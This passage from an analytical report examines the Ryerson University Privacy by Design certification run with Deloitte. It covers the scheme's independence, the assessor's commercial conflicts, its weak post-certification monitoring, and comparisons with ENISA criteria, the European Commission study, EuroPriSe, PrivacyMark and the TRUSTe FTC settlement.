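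In May 2024, TELUS (2024) announced a second certificate from MSECB, for a generative AI tool that answers customers' questions on its website. KPMG again did the evaluation. TELUS called the tool the first of its kind to earn the certification, and said the certificate showed its commitment to protecting users' data. It also described tests it runs, in which one team attacks the tool while another works on its defences. It did not say how long it keeps customers' conversations or whether it uses them to train AI models. Kingsmill noted that TELUS had worked "without the benefit of a body of precedents", and KPMG must also have lacked precedents when it evaluated the tool.

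Esri Canada, which sells mapping software, obtained its certificate on 23 June 2026. Esri Canada (2026) said it was among a "select few organizations globally" to hold one, and that its customers, who include governments and utilities, could have greater confidence in the privacy and security of its cloud service. ISO wrote ISO 31700-1 to protect consumers, but of the four products in the table with certificates for that standard, consumers directly use only the TELUS support tool.

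Esri Canada's certificate is public and contains more information than earlier holders gave in their press releases (Sustainable Management Group, 2026). The audit took place on six days in May and June. Sustainable Management Group plans further audits in June 2027 and June 2028, and the certificate stays valid until June 2029 only if Esri Canada passes them. Under the Ryerson program, the company's own attestation had been enough in the equivalent years.

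SMG certified Esri Canada's management system, meaning the company's rules and procedures for running the cloud service, including how it shuts the service down. The certificate refers to a Statement of Applicability dated 15 April 2026. In ISO's security standards, a document of that name lists the controls a company has chosen to apply and explains why it left others out. A customer who wanted to know what the auditors checked would need to ask Esri Canada for the statement.

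## How independent and how rigorous the certification was

Deloitte examined products for the Ryerson certification, and Ryerson decided whether they passed. ENISA called this division "a best practice" because it helps keep each stage independent. *Data Protection Certification Mechanisms* (Kamara, Leenes and colleagues, 2019) explains that the ISO standard for certification bodies requires different experts to examine a product and to decide whether to certify it. Those experts may work for the same organization, so Ryerson went further than the standard requires by having a separate firm examine the products.

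The arrangement had advantages. Ryerson granted the certificates, so Deloitte could not reward a good client with one. Applicants also had to close their gaps before receiving a certificate. Deloitte, a large audit firm, had a reputation to protect because its business depends on people trusting its reports. Some other schemes had much weaker safeguards. Under the Dutch Privacy Seal MYOBI, a company's own data protection officer could certify the company after training and approval by the scheme.

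Ryerson based its decision on Deloitte's findings. At EuroPriSe, according to ENISA, the certification body checks whether the outside experts' report is complete and plausible and compares it with other certifications. That comparison could reveal that an examiner had been lenient with one applicant. Deloitte mentioned no such check by Ryerson in its brochure.

### Deloitte's commercial interest

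Deloitte wrote the 30 criteria and was the only firm that assessed applicants against them. It probably understood the criteria well because it wrote them. But it also decided what a criterion meant when the wording was vague, and Ryerson had no second assessor's interpretation to compare with Deloitte's.

Kamara and colleagues cite an ISO guide under which certification requirements should be neutral towards assessors, so that any competent firm can apply them. Deloitte's criteria were public, so another firm could have tried to use them. But when KPMG became the assessor, it used its own framework, which suggests that the detailed rules depended more on the assessor than on the certification.

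Deloitte's brochure also listed the certification as one of a "full suite" of privacy services, alongside Privacy Remediation, which means fixing privacy problems. The firm also offered internal audits, training for chief privacy officers and help after a data breach. A firm has a reason to find faults if it sells repairs and a reason to overlook them if it wants to keep the client, and neither incentive makes its assessment more accurate.

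If Deloitte had found a gap and then sold the applicant the repair, Ryerson would have verified the result, so Deloitte would not have immediately approved its own work. Deloitte might still have had to examine that work at the next full assessment. There is no public evidence that Deloitte sold repairs to an applicant, but it did not rule this out in its brochure.

According to a short biography of Kingsmill in the brochure, she developed the program "to help clients launch new, privacy-enhancing technologies". She also often dealt with privacy commissioners on her clients' behalf. This is not improper for a consultant, but it means that Deloitte presented the certification as a service to clients, when the public would have wanted it to be a check on them.

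### Cavoukian's several roles

Cavoukian had created Privacy by Design, led the centre that issued the certificates and promoted the program to companies. Each certificate was useful evidence for her claim that the framework worked in practice. She also had a reason to be strict, because a scandal at a certified company would have embarrassed her. No public document shows whether she took part in individual certification decisions.

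Her centre was an unusual place for a certification body. According to Deloitte, the centre's mission was to "pursue and promote collaborations with industry" on privacy, security and data analytics. That is a normal aim for a university institute, but a certification body must sometimes turn companies down.

Cavoukian had worked with Deloitte while she was still commissioner. On 10 June 2014, three weeks before she was due to start at Ryerson, her office published *Using Privacy by Design to Achieve Big Data Innovation Without Compromising Privacy*, which she had written with two Deloitte employees (Cavoukian, Dewitt and Stewart, 2014). The paper thanks Kingsmill, then at Deloitte, among its contributors. It argues that companies can analyze very large data sets without giving up privacy, and it recommends collecting less personal data, removing identifying details and restricting access.

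They illustrated each recommendation with work that Deloitte had done for a client:

- For an airline, Deloitte built a tool for tracking performance that used no personal information.
- For a government organization, it masked employees' details so that managers could compare injury claims with employers' records of paying wages on time.
- For a mining company, it looked for the causes of accidents without collecting health records, and limited its own analysts' access to the data.

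The advice was sensible, but the paper also advertised Deloitte's services under a regulator's name. Cavoukian and colleagues wrote that the mining company had "engaged our Safety Analytics services", and they called adopting Privacy by Design "a highly worthwhile goal for any organization". Less than a year later, companies could pay Deloitte to assess them against Privacy by Design. *You Can Have It All* (2014), the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's press release for the paper, drew attention to the Deloitte case studies and quoted one of the paper's Deloitte authors.

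Ryerson had already announced Cavoukian's appointment by then, but nothing public shows that she and Deloitte were planning the certification yet. The press release mentions no payment in either direction.

All these ties are conflicts of interest and good reasons to want an outside check, but they are not evidence that Ryerson certified a product that should have failed. That would take an examination showing that a product did not meet the criteria when Ryerson certified it, and nobody appears to have published one. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Scorecards were confidential and an outsider would have had little to work from.

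### Who paid, and who checked the certifiers

Applicants paid for their assessments, and certificate holders paid a fee to renew. Applicants commonly pay for certification, which gives the assessor some reason to please them. At EuroPriSe, applicants negotiate the price of the evaluation with the expert who does it, but the French regulator CNIL charged nothing for its seal.

Deloitte was the only assessor, so applicants could not shop around for a lenient one. But Ryerson also had no other firm to use if it became unhappy with Deloitte's work. PrivacyMark, a much larger Japanese scheme, had 18 assessment bodies and more than 1,200 assessors, according to ENISA.

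The available documents do not show what Deloitte charged, who kept the renewal fee, whether Deloitte and Ryerson paid each other, or whether Cavoukian or her centre earned more when more companies passed. Ryerson may once have published some prices on its website. These details matter because a centre that relied on renewal fees would have lost income by refusing or withdrawing a certificate.

ENISA recorded the accreditation of Ryerson's certification body as "not specified", and no available document names an accreditor. This was not unusual. CNIL had no accreditation, and EuroPriSe and PrivacyMark trained their own assessors or approved outside experts instead of using bodies approved by national accreditors. But CNIL is a public authority, and a company it turned down could appeal to France's highest administrative court. No outside body is known to have checked whether Ryerson's centre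 was competent and impartial.

Deloitte called its staff "Privacy by Design accredited", and its examiners probably got that approval from the Ryerson centre. Kamara and colleagues name Ryerson as the scheme's owner, and in every scheme they studied that used external auditors, the owner approved those auditors. The approval could show that Deloitte's examiners knew the framework, but it did not provide an outside check on the centre itself.

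### The promise of compliance

The conflict of interest is easiest to see in how Deloitte sold the certificate. It promised near-certain compliance, despite the disclaimer in its small print, and told applicants that certification would help them "ensure compliance" and make fines less likely.

A partial defence of the certification is that the legal analysis in the Scorecard could well have brought a company closer to compliance. However, the public could learn nothing about this from the certificate.

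No certification could have supported the stronger promise. Even a certification approved under the GDPR certifies only that an organization met criteria derived from the regulation at a certain time. As ENISA pointed out, it does not certify compliance with the GDPR as a whole.

Researchers disagreed about whether the Ryerson certification was based on law. ENISA said it was based on the seven principles and classified it as independent of legislation. Irene Kamara and colleagues classified it as based on law, and wrote that it included GDPR requirements and went beyond legal compliance. The disagreement is a little surprising because Kamara was also one of the two outside experts who supported ENISA's report.

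The difference may come from different versions of the assessment methodology. ENISA cited one from October 2016, and Kingsmill had produced a newer one by October 2017. Deloitte also compared applicants' practices with a combined set of legal requirements. Given the small print, though, ENISA's description is safer for anyone deciding how much to rely on a certificate.

### Against ENISA's signs of quality

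ENISA's 2017 report ends with a list of features that a good data protection certification should have. ENISA did not grade the eight schemes it surveyed against the list. The table applies the list to the Ryerson program.

| Sign of quality | The Ryerson program |
|---|---|
| Transparent procedures and fees | Partly: Deloitte explained the steps, but ENISA found no prices |
| Public summary reports | No: the public saw only that the certificate was valid |
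| Public criteria and evaluation methods | Yes: Ryerson put both on its website |
| On-the-spot audits as well as document reviews | Partly: Deloitte visited only where it saw a need |
| Regular surveillance after certification | Weak: the holder attested each year that nothing significant had changed |
| Transparent complaints mechanism | Yes, at least in part: Ryerson took complaints online |
| Competent auditors | Probably: Deloitte described a suitable team, but no outside body is known to have checked it |

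Publishing the criteria was the program's best feature. EuroPriSe also published its criteria, but ENISA found no information on how EuroPriSe's examiners decided which criteria applied to a given product.

The lack of published prices would have mattered most to small companies. PrivacyMark based its fees on the applicant's size, so a small firm could see that it would pay less, but a company interested in the Ryerson program apparently had to ask Deloitte for a quote. Ryerson did offer small companies a free self-assessment, the Privacy Toolkit, produced with Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Kamara and colleagues thought the toolkit could prepare a small company for the paid certification, though it did not lead to a certificate by itself.

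Optional site visits are easier to defend than the missing summary reports. For a phone app that runs on rented servers, an examiner may learn more from the code and the data than from the office, but at a clinic with paper records, an examiner has to see who can reach the filing cabinets. Most of the schemes that Kamara and colleagues studied required inspections, though some practitioners argue that a document review gives a good picture and that inspections disrupt a company's work.

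ENISA also distinguished between auditors who check whether a company has a policy on keeping data and those who check whether the policy is good enough. The second check is harder and gives more assurance. Deloitte's test of design covered both, so the initial assessment, at least on paper, did more than confirm that policies existed.

Deloitte's team also looked suitable for the work, since Deloitte said it included a former privacy regulator, privacy lawyers, and specialists in IT and security. A privacy assessment needs both legal and technical knowledge, for example to notice that a backup copy survives deletion and to know that the company has no right to keep it. But Deloitte did not say which of these people would work on a particular application.

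### What the European Commission's study found

The European Commission's *Study on Data Protection Certification Mechanisms* (March 2019), by Kamara and colleagues, is the most detailed outside comparison of the program with its rivals. Tilburg University, the Dutch research organization TNO and the consultancy Civic Consulting carried it out to find lessons for the new certifications under the GDPR.

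The Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society's *EC study on Article 42/43 GDPR* identified 117 schemes and selected 15 for close study. The researchers wanted a varied group of schemes already in operation. They included Ryerson's because it focused on privacy by design and they knew of no scheme within the EU that did, so its selection was not a mark of quality.

For each of the 15 schemes, the researchers filled in a fact sheet from public material, then sent it to the people involved with the scheme and arranged telephone interviews to correct it. This is a reasonable way to learn a scheme's rules, but it cannot show how well an assessor applied them, because the researchers did not re-examine certified products.

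Kamara and colleagues counted seven Ryerson certificates, all from 2017, while ENISA counted seven from 2015 to September 2017. ENISA's dates fit better, since CANATICS had its certificate by May 2016. Orchestra received one in April 2018, bringing the total to at least eight.

Ryerson issued few certificates. EuroPriSe had issued 68 in about nine years, and CNIL had issued 91, with renewals included in both figures. Ryerson's low total could reflect a strict assessment or a lack of demand, and we can't tell which without knowing how many applicants failed or gave up.

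Ryerson's monitoring was among the weakest of the 15 schemes. Kamara and colleagues found that all the schemes had some form of monitoring, but only Ryerson's relied on a voluntary statement from the certificate holder. Five schemes combined scheduled reviews with random checks. Ryerson was more rigorous about renewal, requiring a full reassessment when the three years ran out. Nearly all the other schemes did the same, except EuroPriSe, which looked only at what had changed.

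The researchers noted that frequent full reassessments make certification more expensive, which is a particular problem for small companies. Ryerson's long interval between reassessments saved certificate holders money. There were so few holders that randomly checking one or two a year would have been a cheap improvement.

All 15 schemes had a policy on sanctions. They would usually suspend the certificate, sometimes publicly, and withdraw it if the company did not fix the problem. Some set a deadline of three to six months. Kamara and colleagues do not describe Ryerson's sanctions policy or report whether Ryerson ever applied it. Ryerson could have used its public validation page to show that a certificate had lapsed.

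But Ryerson could withdraw a certificate only after learning that something was wrong. Since it relied on the holders' own statements, complaints from outsiders were especially important. Ryerson was one of only three schemes with a complaints section on its website, along with EuroPriSe and the American company TRUSTe. This was a strength, but users of a certified product would often have struggled to make a good complaint because, although the criteria were public, they could not see how Deloitte had applied them or which parts of the business it had left out.

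### The comparison with TRUSTe

TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, sold privacy seals that companies displayed on their websites. Cavoukian and colleagues cited one of its surveys in their 2014 paper, in which 89% of people said they avoided companies they believed did not protect their privacy. TRUSTe had an obvious interest in that result.

In November 2014, TRUSTe settled with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every seal holder each year, but the FTC alleged that it had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The FTC also objected that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

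Ryerson and Deloitte were more open than TRUSTe, which got into trouble for skipping yearly checks it had promised. Deloitte stated in its brochure that renewal required only an attestation, and it did not hide its own part in the program. There is no sign that Ryerson or Deloitte promised yearly inspections and failed to carry them out. But in the second year, someone relying on either seal was in much the same position, because no outsider had looked at the product again.

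Separating the assessor from the certification body would have helped with some of TRUSTe's problems. Kamara and colleagues list TRUSTe's later certification for international data transfers among the schemes that used only their own auditors. In such a scheme, the certifying company can skip an assessment without anyone outside it noticing. At Ryerson, a missing first assessment would have been obvious, because the centre needed Deloitte's Scorecard before it could decide on certification. Deloitte had no part in the yearly renewals, so the separation gave no such protection there.

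The FTC's case concerned TRUSTe's statements about its own checks, so the FTC did not have to prove that any company with a seal had mishandled personal data. Some of those companies may have met every requirement throughout. The FTC can compel a company to hand over its records, but no authority appears to have examined Ryerson's or Deloitte's records.
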